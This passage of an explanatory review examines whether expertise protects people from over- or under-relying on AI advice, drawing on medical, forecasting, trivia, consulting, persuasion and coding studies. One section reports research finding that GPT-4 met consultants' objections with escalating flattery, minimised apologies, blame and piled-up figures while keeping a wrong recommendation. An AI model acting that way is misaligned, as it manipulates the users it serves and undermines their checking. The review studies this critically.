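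Studies of skin cancer largely avoid the floor effect because doctors identify most cases without AI. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised the share of cancers that generalists caught from 64.6% to 92.5%. However, the share of harmless lesions they correctly identified fell by 6.3%. Expert dermatologists caught only slightly more cancers with AI (86.3%, up from 84.2%), but did at least as well as before on harmless lesions.

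We would expect this if the dermatologists were better at rejecting the AI systems' false alarms. But the generalists may just have become quicker to suspect cancer, and these averages combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. The mammography experiment separated those cases, and its most experienced doctors were the best at resisting wrong suggestions.

### Seeing the AI system's answer first

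The physicians' near-zero loss was measured against their own unaided answers, so it describes physicians who had already committed to a diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI system's answer first may have been easier to mislead. With language-model explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI system's answer first.

The order was random, so differences in skill should distort this comparison less than the one between physicians and students. But the groups were small, and after adjusting for other factors, the difference fell to 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 28.6, so it could be due to chance. When physicians saw only a diagnosis, the order made almost no difference. Among lay people, seeing the AI output first raised the deferential share by 8.4 points on average, but this was not statistically significant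 either. Columbia DBMI and Zewe both report the effect of order without mentioning this uncertainty. The order also made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either experiment.

Deciding first could still help, because people then have their own answer to compare with the system's and have looked at the image before reading the system's explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that an explanation mentioning an irregular border can lead people to reinterpret an ambiguous border as irregular.

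An earlier experiment shows that AI advice can both help and harm experts' judgments. For *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI system's assessment immediately, while the other eight recorded their own first. The table shows their accuracy on the findings that experts were expected to agree on most.

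| | AI assessment first | Own assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who decided before seeing the system's assessment did better when the system was wrong and worse when it was right. On these figures, deciding first would improve overall accuracy only if the system were right less than two-thirds of the time. The system was right about 94% of the time across all findings, and the radiologists who saw its assessment first were slightly more accurate overall (91% compared with 90%). With so few participants, these differences are uncertain.

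Deciding first may have helped partly by making the radiologists stubborn. They changed their assessment in only 5% of the cases where the system disagreed with it. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the system.

Fogliato and colleagues also found that a visual cue could sway experts. The system displayed a red triangle beside any finding that it rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the system's assessment before deciding reported 20% of the findings that it rated just below this threshold and 48% of those just above. For radiologists who decided before seeing it, the figures were 25% and 40%. The system's confidence was almost the same on both sides of the threshold, so the triangle probably caused much of the jump. Whether radiologists saw the assessment before or after deciding made little difference for findings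 that needed immediate care, perhaps because they examined those more closely.

### Comparison with the Qazi trial

Qazi and colleagues' trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' skin disease study, because wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even after they had taken a course on AI. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Xu and colleagues compared physicians' accuracy after wrong advice with their accuracy before any advice, while Qazi and colleagues compared physicians who received some wrong advice with physicians who received only right advice.

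Suppose physicians diagnose 10% of cases correctly alone, 10% with wrong advice and 40% with right advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is the same as when they work alone, but 30 points lower than with right advice.

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, each wrong recommendation lowered physicians' scores on the top diagnosis by an estimated 29 to 37 points compared with a right one. The same comparison in Xu and colleagues' skin disease data shows an accuracy gap of 34.9 points when physicians saw only a diagnosis, and about 22 points when they saw language-model explanations. The tasks were very different, but by this measure the physicians in the skin disease study don't look much more resistant to wrong advice.

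The physicians in the Qazi trial probably had many more correct diagnoses to lose, since physicians in similar trials scored far above 11.5% without AI. The Qazi physicians could also read the AI recommendation before settling on an answer, whereas Xu and colleagues measured resistance in physicians who had already answered.

The errors also differed. Qazi and colleagues planted errors, at least one of which relied on a test result that did not appear in the case. In the skin disease study, the AI system made the errors itself, and the explanations described a photograph that the physician could see. A physician can check a claim about a rash by looking at the photograph again, but has to notice that a test result is missing before questioning a diagnosis based on it.

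## Experts who reject good AI advice

The primary care physicians in the skin disease study would have named the right disease far more often if they had copied the AI system's answers. As AI systems improve, rejecting their answers leads to more mistakes, because more of the rejected answers are right. Several studies report that experts reject good advice, although some of the evidence is weaker than it appears.

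### Quiz players with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments for 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. Each team chose two AI teammates at a time from a pool of systems it knew only by nickname. Entrants in an earlier competition had built the 16 systems on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models. The questions were meant to be hard for both people and AI.

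In one part of the game, a moderator read clues that gradually became easier, and any human or AI player could buzz in with an answer. A wrong answer shut out the player's whole team. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from buzzing for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the system.

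Muting decisions show whether players will delegate to a system before they know its answer. Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each decision gained or lost, and compared the teams with an ideal player who knew in advance when each system would be wrong. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting, and they captured 79% of the possible benefit. They muted too late in 73% of cases, so they usually trusted a bad teammate for too long. They muted too early in 18% of cases, by almost ten questions on average. The one team that lost points by muting was a strong team that did it too readily.

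In the other part of the game, the team agreed on an answer, then saw the suggestions of its two AI teammates, with each AI's confidence and reasons, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which AI to believe would have scored 77.6%, so the players contributed knowledge of their own.

When a team was wrong at first and an AI teammate had the right answer, the team missed the good advice 3.9% of the time. When a team was right at first, its AI teammates misled it 1.7% of the time. Both rates varied greatly with the team's confidence and with whether an AI teammate agreed with its first answer.

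| | Missed good advice | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| Team confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Team unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
| An AI teammate agreed with the team | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| Neither AI teammate agreed | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

(The cases add up to 1,664, although the paper reports 1,440 final answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

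Confident teams accounted for about 30 of the 39 missed opportunities. Unsure teams almost always took the AI system's answer, presumably because they had little to defend. But about 20 of the 39 came from the few cases where one AI teammate had the right answer and the other repeated the team's mistake. These teams rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at the same time, so a dislike of AI can't explain their mistakes.

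The 1.7% also makes the teams look harder to mislead than they were. In most of the 666 cases, at least one AI teammate supported the team's correct answer, so there was little pressure to change it. When neither AI teammate agreed with a confident team, the experts were about equally prone to both errors, missing good advice 8.3% of the time and giving up a right answer 8.9% of the time.

High-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill players, with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22%. These figures are in an appendix that doesn't include the calculation, but a calibration gap is usually the difference between people's average confidence and their accuracy. Better calibration did not necessarily make a team good at using AI. One strong team relied on it too little, one weak team relied on it too much, and middling teams had the best balance. Perhaps strong players are so often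 right when they feel confident that they struggle to recognise the exceptions. With only nine teams, this pattern could easily be chance, and the tournaments included no novices for comparison.

### National security professionals

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared experts (70 American national security professionals) with lay people (301 online workers). Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. They all then received the same advice and could revise their estimates. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from a person.

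The online workers gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either kind of advice. People in such experiments typically move their forecasts 30% of the way towards the advice, and the professionals moved theirs less. When the advice carried the algorithm label, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the advice.

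However, some of the advice was bad. It gave a 20% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 (it sold 76,230) and a 54% chance of the British event, which happened. It gave only a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, which happened two days before the deadline. Logg and colleagues scored each forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The advice scored 0.08, 0.42 and 1.55. Its average of 0.68 was worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

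An expert who ignored the forecast about sanctions was therefore right. The online workers probably benefited from moving part of the way towards the other two forecasts, but three questions are too few to show that discounting advice is generally a mistake. The advice also came from a forecasting tournament held long before today's language models, and it included no arguments. The more lasting finding is that the professionals discounted advice from people as well, so their reluctance was not specific to machines.

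### Doctors who scored lower than GPT-4

The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues is a well-known example of experts apparently failing to benefit from good advice. The 25 physicians who had GPT-4 scored 76%, only 2 points more than the 25 without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone led the physicians without AI by 16 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). These scores don't establish whether the physicians saw excellent answers and ignored them.

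The trial doesn't show that physicians rejected good advice, because it did not report how often they accepted or rejected particular suggestions. The physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4, which a third of them had used at most once, while the researchers gave it the complete case with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. Many of the physicians may never have seen answers as good as those the researchers obtained, which scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in writing prompts could help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, also notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause. It describes another trial, of 92 physicians, in which GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about treatment and care by 6.5 points.

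GPT-4 was a leading model when the physicians used it in late 2023, but it is now far behind. In a more recent study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior physicians improved from 59% to 83% and less senior ones from 42% to 69%. The gains did not differ significantly by seniority, so the senior physicians do not seem to have been especially resistant to the advice. Seeing the same cases twice may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to explain gains of about 25 points.

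A small gain can also mean that experts had little room to improve. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, nonspecialists' treatment decisions improved from 60% correct to 85% with AI support. Expert specialists showed no significant gain, which the researchers attribute to their high scores without AI. Testing whether experts reject good advice requires looking at cases where they were wrong and the system was right.

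### Feeling like an expert

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an experiment on AI systems that sometimes decline to answer, examined the rejection of good advice among people who considered themselves experts. Its 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw an AI system's recommendation, which was always a good option, and could then switch.

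One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the system would give advice only when it rated that advice as useful, but they actually withheld advice on two decisions picked at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often they switched to the recommended option.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
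|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. When they received advice every time, they accepted it about half as often as everyone else. Some of these refusals did no harm, because the person had already chosen the other good option. But self-rated experts also turned down advice that would have corrected a bad choice. Those who received advice every time accepted 57% of such recommendations early in the experiment and 41% later. Among those whose system sometimes withheld advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

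The researchers found no comparable pattern when they measured skill by the accuracy of people's first choices instead of by self-ratings. This is further evidence that feeling like an expert can change behaviour whether or not the feeling is justified, as in the experiments where people claimed to recognise invented terms.

The researchers' explanation is that people who are confident in their own view find it tiring to compare it with one recommendation after another. Self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the system sometimes withheld advice (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6), while other people reported no difference. But acceptance rose by 15 percentage points, and the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about 2 of them, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

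The experiment also included no wrong advice, so we can't tell whether withholding some advice made self-rated experts better at judging the rest or only more willing to accept whatever the system recommended.

### Distrust and discernment

People can resist wrong advice because they recognise that it is wrong (discernment) or because they are reluctant to take any advice (distrust). Both reduce overreliance, but distrust also leads people to reject correct advice (underreliance). We therefore need to measure both overreliance and underreliance to tell discernment from distrust.

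Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, gives each of these a number. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people who receive AI recommendations. Let *R* be the share of right outputs that a person accepts and *W* the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

*d′* = z(*R*) − z(*W*)

*c* = −½[z(*R*) + z(*W*)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A higher *d′* means that the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A higher *c* means that they are less willing to take advice of any kind.

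In a simplified hypothetical example, three people use a system that is right in 80 of 100 cases. They correct every wrong output they reject, but give a wrong answer whenever they reject a right one.

| | Overreliance | Underreliance | *d′* | *c* | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 70% | 10% | 0.76 | −0.90 | 78 |
| Distrustful expert | 30% | 41% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 61 |
| Discerning expert | 30% | 10% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 86 |

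Both experts accept 30% of the wrong outputs, so they would appear equally well protected in a study that tested only wrong advice. But the distrustful expert is no better than the novice at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and gets 17 fewer answers right. Distrust is more useful when the system is poor. If the system were right in only 30 cases, the distrustful expert would get 67 right and the novice 48. A professional who learned to be wary of a weak system may therefore get fewer answers right by staying as wary after it improves.

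The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues without rejecting more right ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found something closer to distrust among tutors. With three of the four ways of presenting AI suggestions, they were more likely than lay people to answer wrongly when the AI was right. Without suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the tutors do not seem to have been worse at the task itself.

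The results of Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) are harder to interpret. *What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answer. Cadets followed wrong advice from an AI system in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. They rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public. The cadets seem to have been better at telling right advice from wrong, since they accepted fewer errors without rejecting more good advice.

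But only about half of the advice was right, so if people rejected right advice in about 45% of all trials, they must have rejected roughly nine in ten pieces of it, even though the public accepted almost a fifth of the wrong advice. The count probably includes cases where the advice matched people's first answer, so they had no reason to switch. If so, the similar figures don't show that cadets were as open to good advice as the public. Cadets changed their answers only about half as often as the public overall, which could reflect distrust or justified confidence. In practice, they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep their answer because they feel sure of it, not because they distrust the system.

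*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of ways to help people use language models, found that measures that reduce overreliance can increase underreliance, where people reject good advice. For example, a warning that AI systems make mistakes gives people a reason to doubt every answer but doesn't help them find the wrong ones.

Experience with particular systems may be more useful. Gor and colleagues found that when a team's two AI teammates disagreed, the team's rate of choosing the right answer rose from 27% to 75% during the tournament. Trusting AI more or less in general could not have produced that improvement, because the players had to decide which of the two systems to believe.

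## Management consultants who challenged GPT-4

In most of the experiments with professionals, the AI system gave its advice once, and the experts could only accept or reject it. A chatbot can also respond when an expert doubts its advice. In 2023, management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used OpenAI's GPT-4 on a business problem that it tended to get wrong. Researchers later examined what GPT-4 wrote when some of the consultants questioned its answer.

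### A problem designed to be hard for GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 758 BCG consultants. They were early in their careers, and their performance could affect their bonuses. A group of 385 worked on a creative task that suited GPT-4, inventing and marketing a new shoe. The other 373 worked on a problem designed to be hard for GPT-4.

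The problem concerned Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Each consultant had up to an hour to write a note telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 would tend to pick the wrong brand if a consultant just gave it the instructions and all the material.

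Everyone first solved a similar problem without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work on the brand problem without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in how to use it.

| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the note (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

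About 85 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand. About 38 would have done so at the error rate of the group without AI, so GPT-4 added about 47 errors.

If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to everyone, most consultants resisted the bad advice. At most 29% of those without training and 40% of those with it overrelied on GPT-4, since some who chose the wrong brand may have reached that answer on their own. But GPT-4 may have given some consultants the right answer, perhaps after further questions. Among those who received only wrong advice, the share who accepted it could then be higher than these figures.

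GPT-4 also made wrong answers look better. The coherence graders did not know which brand was right, and they rated notes recommending the wrong brand about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher when the notes were written with GPT-4 than without it, after adjusting for other factors. A manager who judged the notes by how well they argued could therefore have been misled too. In its own report on the experiment, BCG writes that many participants said they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. Lay people responded similarly to a language model's explanations of skin diagnoses.

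### Training that may have backfired

The training took about 30 minutes. Consultants learned good ways to use GPT-4, saw them applied to an example, and practised on the problem they had just solved. According to BCG, those in the brand experiment also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the trainers warned them against relying on it heavily for such problems.

The trained group still did 10.6 percentage points worse than the group that had GPT-4 without training. If the training made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 times in 100, so the training may have had no effect. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 1, so the training is unlikely to have helped much.

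The trials with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan lacked this comparison with an untrained group. The consultant study included it, but only for a much shorter course and a single problem. Twenty hours of teaching might work better than half an hour, and a warning that GPT-4 can fail at reasoning does not include an instruction to reread the interviews.

BCG suggests that the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Another possibility is that it taught them to hand over more of the work. Trained consultants finished the brand problem about five minutes sooner than untrained ones. On the shoe task, which GPT-4 did well, their work was also slightly better (5.86 out of 10, compared with 5.68). We would expect both results if training made people more willing to accept GPT-4's output but no better at telling good output from bad.

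Nobody has separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by asking consultants how confident they were before and after the training, and by measuring how much of GPT-4's text they copied.

### Skill and familiarity with AI

The consultants who did best on the first problem, without AI, also lost accuracy when they used GPT-4 on the second. BCG puts their loss at 17% of the accuracy without AI, compared with 23% (about 19 percentage points) for consultants as a whole. Skill at this kind of problem may therefore have reduced the harm by about a quarter. The experiment included no lay people, so it can't show how well protected the consultants were compared with the public.

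Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that consultants who had solved the first problem were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand. Those who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to do so. But these figures include people who worked without AI, so they show that skill and experience help with the problem but do not show whether they protect people from GPT-4's mistakes.

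A test of protection needs an extra term in the analysis:

chance of a right answer = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × experience + *d* × (AI × experience)

Here AI is 1 for people who used GPT-4 and 0 for the others. *b* is the effect of GPT-4 on people with no experience, *c* is the benefit of experience without AI, and *d* is how much experience changes the effect of GPT-4. If *d* is zero, experienced people start from a higher level but lose just as much from using GPT-4 as people with no experience. The published analysis does not include the *d* term.

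The same is true of familiarity with AI. Before the experiment, consultants rated their knowledge of text-generating tools, prompting techniques and how language models work, and reported how often they used ChatGPT. Adding these and similar answers to the analysis barely changed the estimated losses. The experiment could have tested whether consultants who knew more about AI were harder to mislead, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues report no separate result for them.

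On the shoe task, some consultants seem to have made the opposite mistake. BCG found that the more they changed GPT-4's draft, the lower their work tended to rank. A 10% increase in the difference from the draft was associated with a drop of around 17 percentile points in rank. This is a correlation, and people who received a poor draft may have changed more of it. Still, the result suggests that the same workforce relied on GPT-4 too much for one task and too little for another.

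### What GPT-4 did when consultants questioned it

BCG's platform recorded every conversation. In a 2025 working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues analysed the conversations about the brand problem. They looked for places where a consultant tried to validate GPT-4's output by checking a fact, pointing out an inconsistency or pushing back against the recommendation. They then classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies as appeals to credibility, logic or emotion, following Aristotle's division of rhetoric.

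Published accounts of the study give different numbers. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) reports a sample of 244 consultants, which matches the two groups that had GPT-4 (119 + 125). Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes 72 consultants who tried to validate the output, and mentions 4,339 prompts. Yam's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 validation attempts.

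The 4,339 prompts probably came from 244 consultants, 72 of whom (30%) challenged GPT-4 a total of 132 times, or just under twice each. Walsh's wording suggests that the 72 wrote all the prompts, about 60 each. That seems unlikely, because consultants with GPT-4 spent an average of 28 minutes on the problem. They would have had to send a prompt every 28 seconds while also reading the replies and writing a note. Spread across all 244, the prompts come to about 18 each, or one about every 90 seconds.

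About 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the conversation. Some of them may have checked its answer against the interviews on their own, which would have been a better test than asking GPT-4.

Walsh describes three stages in GPT-4's replies. When a consultant first questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics and analysis. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances about its effort and transparency, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it combined a wider range of tactics, and the conversation became more like a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

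GPT-4's appeals to credibility included showing calculations, apologising for errors while treating them as minor, and blaming the user for not supplying financial data. The model appealed to logic with comparisons and precise-looking figures, and to emotion by praising the user's judgment and writing "we", as if the two were partners.

An apology from GPT-4 may be especially misleading to an expert. When a consultant spots a wrong figure and GPT-4 apologizes and corrects it, the consultant has evidence that checking works. The consultant can then easily overlook that the recommendation has not changed, or that GPT-4 never explained why the correction made no difference to it.

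### Whether the arguments changed minds

The study provides much more evidence about GPT-4's rhetoric than about its effect. Randazzo told Walsh that users are persuaded or worn down until they accept the output. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* is more cautious and states in its summary that the unrequested data "could overwhelm" users. Walsh does not report how many of the 72 consultants changed their minds or chose the wrong brand.

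Those numbers would help but would not be enough, because people who challenge an answer already doubt it and may be more skilled or more careful than those who don't. A better study would record which brand each consultant favoured before and after every challenge. It would also randomly assign some consultants to a version of GPT-4 that answered objections briefly and neutrally, to see whether the rhetoric made a difference.

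The experiment's overall results limit how much harm GPT-4's rhetoric can have done. Even if all 72 challengers chose the wrong brand, the other 13 of the 85 wrong answers came from people who never challenged GPT-4. If the challengers were wrong as often as everyone else, they gave about 25 of the wrong answers, and people who never challenged it gave the other 60. Accepting GPT-4's answer without challenging it was probably a bigger problem than being persuaded by its rhetoric, unless the persuasion was extremely effective.

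The escalation may also have more ordinary causes. Many consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its answer, and supporting data is a reasonable response to that request. Longer conversations also contain more replies in which each tactic could appear.

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, similarly argues that language models respond much as people do when told to validate an answer. He considers the study's model and Greek categories of rhetoric dated, and doubts that the business problem has a correct answer. He notes that a business student might also defend an approach that a professor had rejected.

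Downes's doubt about the answer matters because GPT-4's persistence looks much less troubling if its recommendation was defensible. About 85% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the "right" brand, so the answer was not arbitrary. But they all worked for the firm that helped write the problem and whose consultants graded the answers, so they may have shared its assumptions. The best reply to Downes is that details in the interviews changed the meaning of the figures, so GPT-4's recommendation is more likely to have come from overlooking evidence than from a different judgment about strategy.

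His objection to the model is harder to answer. The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, which is far behind the leading models of late 2026, and a current model might well solve the brand problem at the first attempt. Newer models can keep defending a false position, as GPT-5 did throughout Jones and colleagues' conversations, but it had been instructed to. The BCG study doesn't show how a current model without such instructions responds when an expert correctly objects.

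Walsh reports the researchers' advice that users learn to recognise the tactics and check facts outside the chat, and that companies have other AI systems criticise the output. Checking outside the chat makes sense whether or not the rhetoric changed anyone's mind, because the interview notes did not depend on GPT-4's reading of them. A second AI system may be a less independent check.

### Persuasion experiments with thousands of people

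Larger experiments, mostly with the general public, have directly measured whether people change their minds. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader. The persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses.

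Claude persuaded people to choose the answer it argued for more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, those who talked to Claude were more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for a wrong one. The instructions included a warning that their partner's input might not be helpful.

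Some of the questions resembled Atir and colleagues' invented financial terms. In one, participants had to say which civilisation lacked a written language, the Incan or the invented "Shiamesh". Someone who knew history well might have noticed the invention, but participants were not allowed to search the web. The BCG consultants had the evidence they needed, so expertise was more likely to help them.

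Other experiments have examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. These conversations were more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words. This study and others suggest that models change attitudes largely by filling conversations with factual claims, which is similar to how GPT-4 first responded to the consultants.

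Factual claims are easier to check than appeals to emotion, which should help experts, but there can be too many to check during a conversation. The models in the study made 466,769 checkable claims, or about six per participant. At two minutes per claim, checking six would take 12 minutes, while the average conversation lasted about nine. Even an expert who recognised some false claims immediately would have to decide which of the others to look up.

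*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that changing people's opinions is different from changing what they do. Its two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the second experiment, a conversation with a model that argued for a real petition raised the share of people who signed it by 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

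In the first experiment, telling models to focus on information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it did not increase signing more than the other instructions did (12 points, compared with 13). In the second experiment, it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Across models and strategies, effects on attitudes did not predict effects on signing.

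This is another reason not to infer what the consultants did from how persuasive GPT-4's replies look. A reply full of figures might impress a consultant without determining which brand they recommend. The comparison is limited because signing a petition expresses a political preference and takes little effort, while the consultants were looking for a right answer and had bonuses at stake.

None of these three experiments was designed to test whether knowledge protects people. Schoenegger and colleagues mainly compared AI with human persuaders, and the political experiments focused on models, strategies and outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues' results held after adjusting for education, age, gender and income, so differences in education between the groups do not explain them. However, this does not show whether more educated people were harder to persuade. The main results also do not show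 whether people who knew the topic or were familiar with AI resisted better. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that participants who rated their own expertise higher were not detectably more resistant.

Testing whether knowledge protects people from persuasion takes a very large sample. Suppose a conversation persuades 20% of poorly informed people but only 15% of well-informed ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers might need about 12,500 people, split into four equal groups by knowledge and by whether they talked to the persuasive model. Political experiments can reach that size. The BCG experiment, with 373 people on the brand problem, could detect only a much larger difference, so the smaller loss among its best performers could easily be due to chance.

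In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford is optimistic about persuasion by facts. He argues that it depends on people trusting what models tell them, and that people will trust models less if the models turn out to be unreliable. This could protect experts sooner than other people, because experts are better placed to notice errors. But the consultants worked on only one problem with GPT-4 and had no run of failures to learn from. Jones and colleagues' experiment with a consistently wrong chatbot suggests that even a run of failures may not be enough.

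## Programmers using code assistants

A programmer who doubts an AI system's code can run it, which is a better check than the consultants had on GPT-4's business advice. But running a program mainly shows whether it works. It rarely shows whether an attacker could break into it, and it can't show whether the programmer would have finished sooner without AI. Researchers have found that programmers often misjudge both.

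### Students writing code with Codex

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people five short programming tasks where security mistakes are easy to make. The researchers randomly chose 33 to have access to OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and only 15% were professionals.

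| Task | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Add a digital signature to a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a name and age to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write out a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The database task shows how the mistakes happened. The easiest solution is to paste whatever name the user types into a database command. If an attacker types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it, allowing the attacker to read or delete records. Codex often wrote code with this flaw, and 36% of the people who had Codex submitted such code, compared with 7% of those who didn't. The C task was the exception to the general pattern, but none of the Codex group's secure answers did everything the task required.

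The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The group without Codex was so small that each person accounts for 7 percentage points of its results. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with Codex, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). When they analyzed each task separately in the same way and corrected for the number of tests, Codex had no significant effect on any of them.

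On every task, people with Codex rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who wrote insecure encryption code rated its security 3.5 on average if they had Codex and 2.0 if they didn't. In the folder task, people with insecure answers trusted Codex much more than people with secure answers did (4.0 compared with 1.5). But participants rated their trust after the work, so some may have trusted Codex less because they had already caught it making a mistake. The difference therefore doesn't prove that distrust protected anyone.

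People who wrote secure code also tended to work differently. About 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything Codex had produced. Codex has a "temperature" setting that controls how varied its output is. In the encryption task, 70% of people who left it unchanged wrote insecure code, compared with 20% of those who changed it. Changing the setting may itself have helped, or the people who changed it may have been more comfortable with programming tools. People who accepted Codex's code often used its last output as their next prompt, but people who wrote secure code did this much less often. Only about 1% of all prompts mentioned security.

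Knowledge of security seems to have helped. People who had not taken a security class had about half the odds of writing a secure answer of those who had. People with security experience also copied less of Codex's output in the encryption task (9% compared with 22%) and the database task (7% compared with 25%). In the other three tasks, the two groups copied almost the same amount. As in the consultant experiment, the published analysis shows that knowledge was linked to better work overall, but does not show whether it reduced the harm from using AI.

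### Professionals who made the same mistakes without AI

Most of Perry and colleagues' participants were students, and the model they used is now obsolete. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional developers they hired through a freelancing website. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, and another without AI. The tasks were to open a secure connection to a server and to count the unread messages in a person's Gmail inbox after getting permission through Google's login system. The researchers told all the developers that they would judge the code on security as well as on whether it worked.

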